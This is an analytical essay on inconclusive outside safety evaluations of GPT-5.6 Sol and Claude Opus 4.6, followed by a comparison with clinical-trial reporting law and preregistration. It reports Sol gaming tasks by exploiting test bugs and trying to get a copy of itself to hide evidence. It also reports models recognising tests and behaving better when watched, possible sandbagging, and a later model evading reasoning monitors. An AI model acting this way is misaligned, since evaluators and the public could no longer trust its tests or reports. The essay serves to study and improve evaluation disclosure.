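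Sol often cheated on the tasks. METR defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software, but doesn't give the rate in its post. It says the wording of prompts and instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

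METR calculated the horizon under three rules. The last column of the table is illustrative and shows how often Sol would complete a 16-hour task if its curve were as shallow as Opus 4.6's.

| Cheating attempts counted as | 50% horizon | 95 percent interval | Implied success on a 16-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 45% |
| Missing | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 71% |
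| Successes | over 270 hours | not given | at least 84% |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, but the success rates they imply on a 16-hour task differ by only about 40 percentage points.

Dropping the cheating attempts removes the data that matter most. If Sol cheated in all six attempts at a task, the task drops out entirely, and METR reports that this left it with no data for several informative long tasks. Short tasks can't replace them. On the same shallow curve, horizons of 11.3 and 270 hours correspond to predicted success rates of 91 and 98 percent on a 15-minute task, which are hard to tell apart, and 45 and 84 percent on a 16-hour task. Without enough long tasks, the fit has to extrapolate from short ones, and the upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

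Dropping the attempts where Sol cheated also makes the estimate too high if it cheated mainly when it was stuck. METR's standard rule can make the estimate too low, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut.

A small correction in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 illustrates how harsh the standard rule can be. (A system card is the report on testing and safety that a company publishes with a model.) Anthropic found that the model had reached 11 answers in a web-search benchmark by unintended routes. It blocked the leaked material and reran those questions, and 8 of the 11 answers were still correct. Counting all 11 as failures, as the standard rule requires, would have lowered the model's score by about 0.9 percentage points, while the reruns lowered it by 0.24. Looking up facts is too different from long programming tasks to assume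 the same proportion for Sol, but METR could also close the loopholes and repeat the affected tasks. That would be better than any of its three rules, although it would take time and a model that looks for loopholes may find new ones.

The first row would have looked ordinary on its own. Its interval is 5 to 40 hours, and METR had already published one of 5.3 to 60.6 hours for Opus 4.6. The interval accounts for chance in which tasks are in the suite and how each run turns out, but not for the choice of rule. Even 11.3 hours isn't a firm lower limit, because any cheating METR failed to detect counts as success. METR published all three figures and wrote that none was a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities.

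Some coverage used the lowest figure despite METR's warning. The Decoder relayed the warning but said in a subheading that Anthropic's Mythos "still leads", because Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours in an earlier test. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* likewise placed Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6 under the standard rule, before explaining why the estimate was unusable. Sol's estimate is far above 16 hours under either of the other rules, so the data do not show whether Sol or Mythos Preview is ahead.

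### A judgement about automated research

METR nevertheless concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development. It also judged that Sol did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

METR infers from Sol's scores on other benchmarks and the long-term trend in AI capabilities that Sol is not far beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It assumes that those models cannot fully automate AI research, and concludes that Sol can't either. The argument doesn't use any of the three horizons, so its conclusion doesn't depend on the measurement that failed.

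It does depend on OpenAI, which supplied the benchmark scores. METR doesn't name the benchmarks in its post, so readers can't check how demanding they were. Cheating on them is a minor concern here, because it would inflate Sol's scores, and if even inflated scores are not far ahead, Sol is unlikely to be far ahead in reality. Scores that were too low would be a greater problem. OpenAI could have shared an unrepresentative selection, or the model could have held back. In a progress report that February, METR (2026) had warned that capable models may moderate their performance in evaluations.

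OpenAI's public figures are consistent with the inference but add little support for it. R&D World reports that Sol scored 88.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on command-line work, and that its predecessor GPT-5.5 scored 88.0. Both scores are so close to the maximum that even a much more capable model could not have scored much higher.

METR estimates that time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, or every 89 days if measured from 2024. Starting from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in early February, those rates give a rough forecast of 25 to 36 hours by late June, which would be a long way from full automation. But the trend describes typical models, and evaluators test each new model partly because it may not be typical, so the forecast can't rule out the jump that the test was meant to detect.

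The conclusion is still plausible because full automation would require so much. METR's tasks are self-contained, and software can score them. Real research involves unclear goals, other people and background knowledge that a newcomer lacks, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Even a reliable estimate of a 270-hour horizon, or nearly seven working weeks, would not have shown that a model could run a research programme alone.

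OpenAI makes a stronger claim than METR does. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that Sol does not reach even the "High" level for self-improvement, which is below "Critical". METR's post takes no position on the "High" level, so OpenAI can't cite METR's judgement for this claim and needs its own evidence.

### Reassurance from visible misconduct

METR also found Sol's bad behaviour somewhat reassuring. OpenAI had told METR about incidents inside the company, and METR had itself seen the model cheat. METR reasoned that a developer that detects and reports such conduct would probably also detect something worse, such as a systematic pursuit of power. It credits OpenAI with closely monitoring internal use of the model and with not training on the model's written reasoning, which could teach it to hide its intentions.

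OpenAI disclosed a good deal. It had its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, respond in simulations based on real use, including coding tasks from its own employees. Transformer reports that in about 1 in 400 of these tasks, Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to.

Monitoring that catches clumsy misconduct may not catch a more careful model. METR concedes much of this. Some of the incidents involved Sol trying to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence, and METR warns that a future model with far fewer incidents could worry it more, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. A low count could therefore mean either that the model behaves well or that it hides its misconduct well. METR thinks that telling these apart requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which testers do not get in an ordinary evaluation before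 release.

### OpenAI's right to approve the text

METR did the work under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post before publication. METR describes an informal understanding that the team would check only for confidential information, and says it did not change any conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review. METR could freely publish anything that depended only on information that had since become public.

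OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR discloses this in a footnote and tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public can rely on.

These terms matter most when a conclusion is withheld, because if OpenAI had blocked a finding, the post might have looked the same as if there had been nothing to report. There is no evidence that this happened. By November, METR had better terms for its assessment of Anthropic. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether any findings depended significantly on it.

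### Apollo's testing of Claude Opus 4.6

In its system card, Anthropic writes that Apollo's work "did not yield conclusive results" and then prints a five-sentence summary that Apollo co-wrote and endorsed. This passage is more specific than the one-sentence account commentators often give, that the model knew it was being tested.

According to the summary, Apollo received early versions of the model on 24 and 26 January 2026. In preliminary testing, it found no egregious misalignment, meaning no flagrant pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. It also observed "high levels of verbalized evaluation awareness", meaning that the model often said it was being tested. Apollo therefore believed that it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. It expected these to take a significant amount of time and decided not to give a formal assessment.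 The summary states that the testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6".

So Apollo stopped because of both the model's awareness and the time better experiments would have taken. The card doesn't give a deadline. Its first correction is dated 6 February, so Anthropic published it no more than 13 days after Apollo first had access.

Awareness matters because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share a of the test situations and behaves perfectly in those, and misbehaves at a rate r in the rest, testers will observe a rate of only

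(1 − a) × r.

A model might misbehave in 2 percent of real situations but recognise 90 percent of tests and behave well in those. Testers would then observe misconduct in 0.2 percent of runs, and would have a 37 percent chance of seeing none in 500 independent runs. If the model recognised no tests, that chance would be about 1 in 24,000. Testers could correct for this if they knew what share of tests the model recognised, but they can count only the runs in which its output mentions that it may be in a test.

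The same card contains evidence that such remarks are a poor guide to whether a model can recognise a test. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 4.6 for three working days to see whether it would sabotage AI safety research. The model mentioned being tested in only 2.3 percent of interactions, compared with about 11 percent for two earlier Claude models. But when the testers asked it directly about a single interaction, it recognised the test 45.5 percent of the time, while the other two did so 15 percent of the time or less. When shown one real conversation and one test, it picked out the test 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing.

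Apollo and the institute got very different results for how often versions of the same model said they were being tested. Their scenarios probably differed, which suggests the rate depends on the test as well as the model. Discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test would not solve the problem, because a model that recognizes a test may not say so in most cases.

Anthropic also tried to suppress the model's internal signs of awareness. The company reports, in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, that this modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, especially cooperation with misuse, and had little effect in other tests. This is some evidence that ordinary tests make the model look slightly better behaved than it is, though the suppression might have changed more than its awareness.

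Unlike Apollo, the institute reported a finding. It saw no sabotage of research in its tasks, but warned that the model might sabotage very rarely, wait until it was confident of not being caught, or behave differently because it recognised the test. This finding accurately describes what happened in the tests and tells readers more than Apollo's refusal does, though the refusal makes it harder to present a few days of preliminary work as evidence that the model is safe.

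### Whether Anthropic treated the result as a footnote

Critics accuse Anthropic of treating an alarming result as a minor procedural detail. They argue that if a specialist tester can't get a clear result because the model recognises tests, Anthropic's own behavioural tests are open to the same doubt, and that Anthropic should have addressed this in the card.

The passage has a numbered section and an entry in the table of contents, so it is not literally a footnote. But it takes up less than a page in a card of more than 200 pages, and the abstract calls Opus 4.6 "a well-aligned model" without mentioning that one of the outside testers had declined to give an assessment. Anthropic does devote a whole part of the card to the underlying problem, evaluation awareness.

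The disclosure is easier to defend than the charge against it suggests. Anthropic let Apollo's testers help write the summary and printed their statement that the work was not evidence either way. It could have quoted only the accurate finding that there was no egregious misalignment, or left Apollo out entirely, and few people would have noticed. If companies are criticized more for admitting an inconclusive test than for concealing one, they will have a reason to conceal such tests.

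Mowshowitz agrees with the decision to release the model but criticizes the schedule. He thinks Anthropic's process is breaking down and worries that the company welcomes outside testing only if it takes about three days. The UK institute had three days, but the card gives no such limit for Apollo. His criticism of the schedule still holds, because Apollo gave time as a reason for stopping.

He also quotes two people who disagree about what the awareness means. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind argues that tests share artificial features that a capable model will naturally recognise, so the result is not in itself a bad sign. If he is right, more realistic tests might work. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo, says it is becoming harder to tell a truly aligned model from one that is merely responding to the test, and that Apollo is working on methods less sensitive to awareness.

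### Unreliable numbers and no number

| | METR and GPT-5.6 Sol | Apollo and Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | How difficult are the tasks it can complete? | Does it have unintended goals? |
| What went wrong | The result depended on how METR counted cheating | The model often remarked that it was in a test |
| Kind of run | Void | Abandoned |
| What readers got | Three estimates and a judgement from other evidence | A short summary and no judgement |
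| Where it appeared | On METR's website, after OpenAI's approval | In Anthropic's system card, in agreed words |

METR's numbers were worth publishing even though METR trusted none of them. Readers can see from them how much the estimate depends on how cheating is treated, and another team could argue for a different rule. But publishing them also means that people can quote 11.3 hours as if it were a result. Apollo gave no figure that could be misquoted this way, but readers can't tell how close it came to an answer, because the card doesn't give the number of tests or the rate of awareness.

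OpenAI gave Sol to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June, the day METR's post appeared. OpenAI says it began with this limited preview at the request of the US government, so the restriction was not a response to METR's result. The system card for the wider launch is dated 9 July, 13 days later. That would have been enough time for roughly one more round of tests, since METR says a full evaluation takes one to two weeks or more.

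Anthropic released Opus 4.6 under ASL-3, the third level of its safeguards. To decide this, it partly had to judge whether the model could replace a junior researcher, a different question from Apollo's. Here too the planned measurement was no longer conclusive, because the model had roughly reached the benchmark thresholds that Anthropic used to rule out the next level. The company therefore relied mainly on its impressions of the model and on a survey of 16 employees.

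According to the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, 11 of the 16 thought it unlikely that the model could do such a researcher's job within three months, even with better tools. Three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic contacted those five, some of whom had given other answers that seemed to contradict these views. It found that each had either meant an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection, and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model could reach the threshold. The follow-up may well have corrected real misunderstandings. But if Anthropic did not question the other 11 in the same way, it could correct only answers that were too optimistic about the model, which is similar to repeating only disappointing runs.

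### What a developer may say about safety

A developer whose outside test gave no answer may report that the test took place, what access the testers had and why they reached no conclusion. It shouldn't count the test among its evidence. In terms of probability, a test result changes the odds that a model is safe by the factor

P(result if safe) / P(result if unsafe).

If the result is about equally likely in both cases, the factor is close to 1 and the odds barely change. Apollo's closing statement implies a factor of about 1. It would be true to say that Opus 4.6 was "independently tested before release", but most readers would take that to mean the factor was well above 1.

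Anthropic later came close to this problem in its report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, where it claims that its alignment assessment, which drew partly on "external testing", found no evidence of dangerous and coherent misaligned goals. The wording appears in a list of claims in a review by METR (2026). The UK institute's tests are enough to make the claim accurate. But Apollo had said that its own work was not evidence for or against alignment, so Anthropic should name the institute wherever it makes this claim and add that Apollo reached no conclusion.

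METR's judgement about Sol rests partly on scores that OpenAI supplied, so it would be circular for OpenAI to cite that judgement as independent confirmation that the scores were right. OpenAI can fairly say that METR, after seeing the scores and considering the trend, agreed that the model was below the Critical level.

Neither company was wrong to release its model just because an outside test gave no usable result. Such a test doesn't show that a model is safe or dangerous, and the company may have enough evidence of its own. But if a test without a usable result never delays or limits a release, a company loses nothing by giving testers too little time. To prevent this, a company and its testers could agree beforehand on what happens in that case, such as two more weeks of access or a release to fewer customers. A company has more reason to wait when its case for release relies more heavily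 on the outside test.

### Results on newer models

METR has since extended its measurements. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents new evaluations of public models, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite, and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities continue to grow exponentially.

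The models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are more relevant to automated research than a time horizon is, because a researcher has to decide which questions are worth asking.

Longer tasks address the shortage of data above 16 hours, but they don't stop a model from cheating. Human-graded tasks may have fewer software loopholes, although they cost more to score and graders can disagree. METR also has measurements that don't depend on its own tasks. In its November assessment of Anthropic, it used the company's index of benchmark scores, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

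OpenAI's system card for the newer GPT-5.6 includes Apollo's evaluation of sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming in a test. According to Transformer, Apollo found that Sol said far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. This removes the obstacle Apollo met with Opus 4.6 only if Sol actually recognised fewer tests. OpenAI cautions in the card that Sol might have recognised tests without saying so, and METR had noticed Sol reasoning about the test environment.

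The problem persists in OpenAI's later models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released to meet the High level for self-improvement.

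## Reporting rules for failed and unfinished studies

Public knowledge of the outside tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 depended largely on what the companies and testers agreed to publish. A US law has required many medical researchers to disclose their results since 2007, and other researchers have measured how often they comply. Those measurements are the best available evidence of what disclosure rules achieve.

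### Trial registers and the duty to report

A trial register is a public database in which researchers enter a study before they recruit the first patient. The entry names the treatment and the primary outcome, the medical term for a primary measurement. If no results follow, anyone can see that they are missing. Demand for registers grew after companies withheld unwelcome findings. Sim and Detmer (2005), in *Beyond Trial Registration*, give the example of GlaxoSmithKline, which in 2004 settled a $2.5 million lawsuit for suppressing trial results that showed its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts in children.

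The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 requires the sponsors of certain trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register, within one year of the primary completion date, when the last participant has the final examination for the primary outcome. Detailed regulations that took effect in 2017 allow the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day, so a sponsor that posts results a year late could be fined over $3.6 million.

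A sponsor that stops a trial early still has this duty. The regulations define the primary completion date the same way for terminated and completed trials, so the year begins with the last examination that took place. If the sponsor stopped before measuring an outcome, it enters zero participants for that outcome. Only a trial that never enrolled anyone has no results to report. An equivalent rule for AI would require an entry for every incomplete or abandoned run that produced at least one answer.

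For *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked the whole register in September 2019 and found 4,209 trials, including terminated ones, whose results were due under the new regulations.

| Results on the register | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within the year | 1,722 | 40.9% |
| Late | 964 | 22.9% |
| Not at all | 1,523 | 36.2% |

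Companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and other non-government sponsors. Sponsors with many registered trials reported on time far more often than those with few, which suggests that some of the failures come from inexperience. The US government did worst, reporting 31.4 percent of its own trials on time. Compliance stopped improving in July 2018, and DeVito and colleagues saw no sign that regulators had enforced the law.

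These figures cover only the register, and some of the missing results appeared elsewhere. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials that reached primary completion between 2014 and 2017. It found that 46 percent had results on a register, but 81 percent had reported results somewhere within five years, most often in a journal. In February 2020, after DeVito and colleagues had made their count, a US federal court extended the reporting duty to trials conducted between 2007 and 2017.

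Guidance without a law behind it appears to achieve much less. In 2015, the World Health Organization published a position statement calling for every trial to make its methods and results available (Goldacre, 2015, *How to Get All Trials Reported*). Five years later, *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that only 26 trials, or 1.6 percent of those examined, had met the organisation's standard for reporting on the register. US law covered almost none of the overdue trials. The two studies used different criteria, so the gap between 1.6 and 40.9 percent does not measure the effect of a law. Still, the low rate is a warning for AI, where most of the rules are guidance.

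### The 74 antidepressant trials

A 2008 study shows how much unreported trials can distort the evidence. Companies that want to sell a drug in the United States must give the FDA the results of all their mid-stage and late-stage trials. The psychiatrist Erick Turner and his colleagues could therefore compare a complete set of 74 antidepressant trials with what the companies had published. The counts below come from two later summaries, *Reporting bias in medical research* and *Does Publication Bias Inflate the Apparent Efficacy of Psychological Treatment*.

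| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA's verdict | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 trials published in journals, 48 (94 percent) appeared to be positive. In the FDA's files, 38 of 74 (51 percent) were positive. The published trials also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full set did, and both differences could arise without false data in any trial.

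A disclosure rule should require a separate result for each run, because a company can publish something about every run and still hide a failure. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* reports that 32 of the 74 drug trials never had an article of their own. Nine of those appeared nowhere, and 23 appeared only in articles that combined several trials. For most of the 23, the combined articles did not give the trial's own result against placebo. One trial of the drug duloxetine contributed to 44 such articles. An AI company could similarly hide a failed run by publishing only an average that includes it.

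*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four newer drugs. The share of negative trials that companies published accurately rose from 11 percent for the older drugs to 47 percent for the newer ones. (The table counts three accurately published older trials, which would be 8 percent, so the later paper seems to count one more.) The journals also exaggerated the newer drugs' benefit less. The drugs' advantage over placebo was 0.24 standard deviations in the FDA's files and 0.29 in the journals, a gap of 0.05, compared with 0.10 for the older drugs.

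In the years between the two groups of drugs, medical journals began to require registration and Congress passed the reporting law, so the rules may well have helped. They probably don't explain all of the improvement, because the newer trials were also about three times as large, and a large trial is harder to ignore. The improvement was also uneven. The FDA's files held seven trials from the maker of vilazodone, and only the two positive ones were published in a journal. Turner and colleagues give no registration number for any of the five negative trials, so a search of the register would probably not have revealed them.

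### Registered reports

A register lets outsiders notice a missing null result, but a journal can still refuse to publish it. Registered reports are meant to prevent this. Researchers submit their introduction and methods to a journal before they collect data. If the reviewers approve, the editors promise to publish the study whatever it finds, provided the researchers follow the plan.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis tested was supported in 44 percent of the registered reports and 96 percent of the ordinary papers. Researchers may prefer registered reports for hypotheses they doubt, so publication bias may not explain the whole gap.

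The 96 percent is hard to explain without some kind of selection, however. If a share π of the tested hypotheses is true, w is the power of the studies and α is the rate of false alarms, the expected share of positive results is

πw + (1 − π)α.

With the usual power of 80 percent and a false alarm rate of 5 percent, even a field that tested only true hypotheses would get 80 percent positive results. If half its hypotheses were true, 42.5 percent of its results would be positive, which is close to the figure for registered reports.

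Registered reports protect null results better than they protect runs voided by failed quality checks. Rubin (2020), in *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?*, notes that editors base their promise to publish on the introduction, the methods and the study's quality checks. A team can therefore count on publication if its evaluation finds no effect, but perhaps not if its AI judge fails its stability check, as Zhu and Zhang's did. A journal could also promise to publish a short report on any approved study that fails its checks.

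Few AI researchers use either format. *Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) states that AI conferences and journals do not require preregistration. NeurIPS held preregistration workshops in 2020 and 2021, but they attracted few papers compared with the main conference.

### Disclosure guidance for AI evaluators

The most detailed guidance is *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators who use automated tests. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union. The network asks evaluators to keep full logs, to label each run as debugging, development or final, and to record which settings they tried and discarded. When something goes wrong, they should document the fault, decide whether to repeat the affected part and record what they changed.

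An evaluator who followed this advice would have most of the records that a reader needs, but the network does not ask evaluators to publish their logs, only to keep them. Its guide has no rule on excluding items from a score and does not mention abandoned evaluations or null results. The guide also does not cover tests of AI agents, tests of how models tend to behave or trials with human participants, though the network says that many of the guide's practices suit agents too. METR's time horizons, Apollo's work on Claude Opus 4.6 and the laboratory trial with novices all fall into these categories.

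The network calls preregistration best practice but describes it as an internal procedure. It says evaluators should write, review and approve the experiments, along with draft reports of results, before they start work with the model. This would discourage a team from changing its question halfway through. Unless the team also deposits the plan somewhere public, outsiders still can't tell that an evaluation went unreported.

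The Canadian government hosts a second text from the AAIMES Network, *What information should AI evaluators share?*. It proposes that evaluators disclose at least the test's purpose and method, the model's version and settings, the result's limits and any conflicts of interest. It does not mention crashed runs, exclusions, repeated runs, abandoned evaluations or null results.

An evaluator could meet all five of these requirements and still mislead readers. The post recommends confidence intervals and gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, for an interval of 74 to 89 percent. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80 percent and an evaluator runs five different sets of 100 questions but reports only the highest score. That score would average nearly 85 percent, but its interval would be no wider than a single run's, so readers would need to know about the other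 four runs.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) goes further on exclusions. It asks evaluators to report how many items were spoiled by refusals, which tasks were broken, and which apparent successes they disqualified. As an example, it cites METR's test of GPT-5.4, in which removing successes that came from cheating reduced the time horizon from about 13 hours to about 6.

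OpenAI also asks for the number of attempts and retries, but it lists them with tokens and time as part of the model's budget. An evaluator could report that the model had three attempts at each task without mentioning that the team ran the whole evaluation four times. The playbook covers crashes only where faulty tools or missing files made a task unsolvable. It does not cover abandoned evaluations or null results, or who decides whether an outside test is published, although OpenAI had that power over part of METR's work on Sol.

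| | International Network, guide | AAIMES Network, post | OpenAI, playbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashed runs | Keep logs, document faults | No mention | Only as broken tasks |
| Exclusions | Discarded settings, not items | No mention | Refusals, broken tasks, disqualified successes |
| Repeated attempts | Record reruns and changes | No mention | The model's retries, not the team's reruns |
| Abandoned evaluations | No mention | No mention | No mention |
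| Null results | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| Binding | No | No | No |

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is closer to law. Its safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the network points out in its guide. The result should not come from a fault in the test, it should hold outside the test, and others should be able to reproduce it. A company that concealed a failed validity check could hardly claim to have demonstrated internal validity.

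But these standards apply to the evaluations a company relies on. None of the three requires it to list crashed runs, excluded items, repeated attempts, abandoned evaluations or tests that found nothing. Signing the code is voluntary. Companies that sign can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, which apply whether or not they sign.

### Preregistering experiments with AI agents

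A more demanding proposal, from Vaccaro's (2026) academic paper *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, is that conferences, journals and funders should make preregistration standard for studies of how AI agents behave. The paper simulates anchoring, the tendency to give an estimate close to a number one has just seen. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and analysis, the measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher could have picked a few combinations and reported that models show anchoring, that they don't, or that they do the opposite.

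Vaccaro's template asks researchers to register the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the sampling settings and the limit on retries. They also decide beforehand how to treat refused or malformed replies. If they plan to check a result with several models or prompts, they list and report all of them. They may adapt the study to early results if they wrote a rule for this in advance, such as using harder questions if accuracy exceeds 90 percent. They only need to label exploratory work as exploratory.

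These rules would prevent many of the disputes over missing answers and repeated runs, but critics doubt that preregistration can work in AI research.

#### Private trial runs before registration

A team can try out an experiment in private and register only the version that worked. Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, point out that a clinical trial clearly starts when the first patient is treated, but research on language technology has no such starting point. Most of its studies also reuse existing data. Vaccaro proposes requiring researchers to disclose their pilot tests, including how many prompts and models they tried. A dishonest team could still lie, but it would take a greater risk than if nobody had asked.

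Late registration is common even in medicine. The California study found that researchers had registered only 64 percent of the trials in advance. Outsiders could count the others because a trial leaves dated records that its researchers don't fully control, but an AI experiment can start and finish in an afternoon without anyone outside the team knowing.

The harm done by a private trial run depends on whether the registered run produces fresh data. Suppose a team tries five prompts that have no real effect, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. The chance that at least one appears to work is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. If the team registers a prompt that appeared to work and tests it on new questions, the chance of a false alarm is again 5 percent, so the trial run has not harmed the test.

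If a team sends the same questions to the same model again, most of the answers may be the same, and any false alarm from the first run will probably recur. Medical trials get fresh data automatically from new patients, but AI researchers have to arrange for it, for example by testing models that did not exist when they registered the plan, or by having an outside body hold the final questions until the plan is fixed.

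#### Registered studies that nobody publishes

Registration does not make anyone publish. More than a third of the medical trials that DeVito and colleagues examined had no results on the register, despite a legal deadline and the threat of large fines. A voluntary register of AI evaluations would probably be missing a larger share of results.

A register does show which results are missing. This let DeVito and colleagues count 1,523 unreported trials, score each large sponsor and keep a public website up to date with the results. They suggest that such public audits may help until regulators enforce the law. An AI register could run these audits automatically if it gave each entry a due date and marked the entry as overdue when no results had been reported by then.

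Turner's team could find unregistered trials because companies had to give the FDA all their results to get a drug approved, but AI has no comparable file that researchers can open. Outsiders might find unregistered evaluations through a company that served the model or a site that hosted the test, as Chatbot Arena does for private variants. When a developer tests its own model on its own machines, no outside company has a record of the test, so a register would contain only what the developer chose to enter.

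#### Runs too cheap and numerous to list

Vaccaro quotes the economist John Horton and his colleagues, who doubt that preregistration is worthwhile "when it costs $1 and 30 seconds to run an experiment". Vaccaro replies that low costs make preregistration more necessary, because a team can keep running experiments until one works. Researchers who review existing medical studies can also repeat their analyses at almost no cost, and they now widely accept registration.

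That is a good argument for constraining cheap experiments, but it is unclear who would read a list of thousands of runs. Medical law keeps the number manageable by covering only some studies. DeVito and colleagues downloaded 316,342 trials from ClinicalTrials.gov and excluded 93 percent because the reporting rules did not apply to those trials. Søgaard and colleagues similarly propose limiting preregistration in AI to research in which a false result could do serious harm, such as work on medical or legal decisions.

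A workable rule for AI could require a full entry for any evaluation that a company intends to cite publicly or use in deciding whether to release a model. For all other evaluations, an automatic count would be enough, such as "41 development runs, 6 of which crashed". Zhu and Zhang's software logged almost 53,000 requests automatically, so keeping count takes little effort.

A team could call a disappointing run "development" after seeing the result, just as it could call it "debugging", so the register would have to record the label before the run starts. A sponsor can't easily relabel a clinical trial this way once patients have agreed to take part.

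#### Open data as a substitute

Rubin considers preregistration unnecessary if researchers publish their data, materials and code, explain their choices and show that other reasonable analyses give the same result. Readers can then judge the study regardless of what the researchers originally planned. This works well for choices about how to analyze a data set, because others could rerun any failed analyses the team deleted.

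Publishing data helps less with missing runs, because an experiment that crashed, or that the team stopped when the early answers looked bad, may never enter the published data. Vaccaro makes a similar point about open code, which lets others repeat the final experiment but does not reveal earlier versions. Rubin replies that hiding relevant tests would be fraud, and that fraudsters can also abuse preregistration. But a team can leave out an abandoned run in good faith because it thinks the run was worthless, and a form with a question about abandoned runs would reveal the omission.

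Rubin also argues that null results are not evidence of anything, so reporting more of them adds little. This is often true of a single small study, but it is a poor guide to a whole literature. Leaving out the studies that found little makes the average of the rest too high, as happened with the antidepressant trials. Rubin accepts that null results can make such averages more precise.

### A disclosure entry for an unfinished evaluation

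A useful entry can be short. The one below is for the imaginary team whose test of 500 programming tasks stopped after 310.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Planned | 500 programming tasks in random order, one attempt each, with a fixed version of the model. The primary measurement was the share of tasks solved. The team registered this plan on 2 March. |
| Ran | One run, which began on 4 March. The model finished 310 tasks and solved 217. The software never sent the other 190. Before registration, the team made two debugging runs on 20 practice tasks. |
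| Why it stopped | The provider's service failed on the afternoon of 4 March. The team did not restart the run because the company was due to release the model on 6 March. |
| Who had seen results | Two engineers could see the running score. The manager who decided against a restart had seen it after 250 tasks. |
| What the team kept | All requests, replies and error records for the 310 tasks. The team published a hash of the files on 5 March and will show them to outside reviewers. |
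| Claims withdrawn | That the model solves 70 percent of the 500 tasks, and that it scores higher than its predecessor on the full set. |
| Next report due | 30 April, with the results of a new run or a statement that the team has abandoned the evaluation. |

A team would be most tempted to leave out the fourth line. The outage had nothing to do with the score, but the manager knew the score when deciding not to restart, so readers can't rule out that a worse score would have led to a second run. The entry isn't an accusation, but it lets readers consider that possibility.
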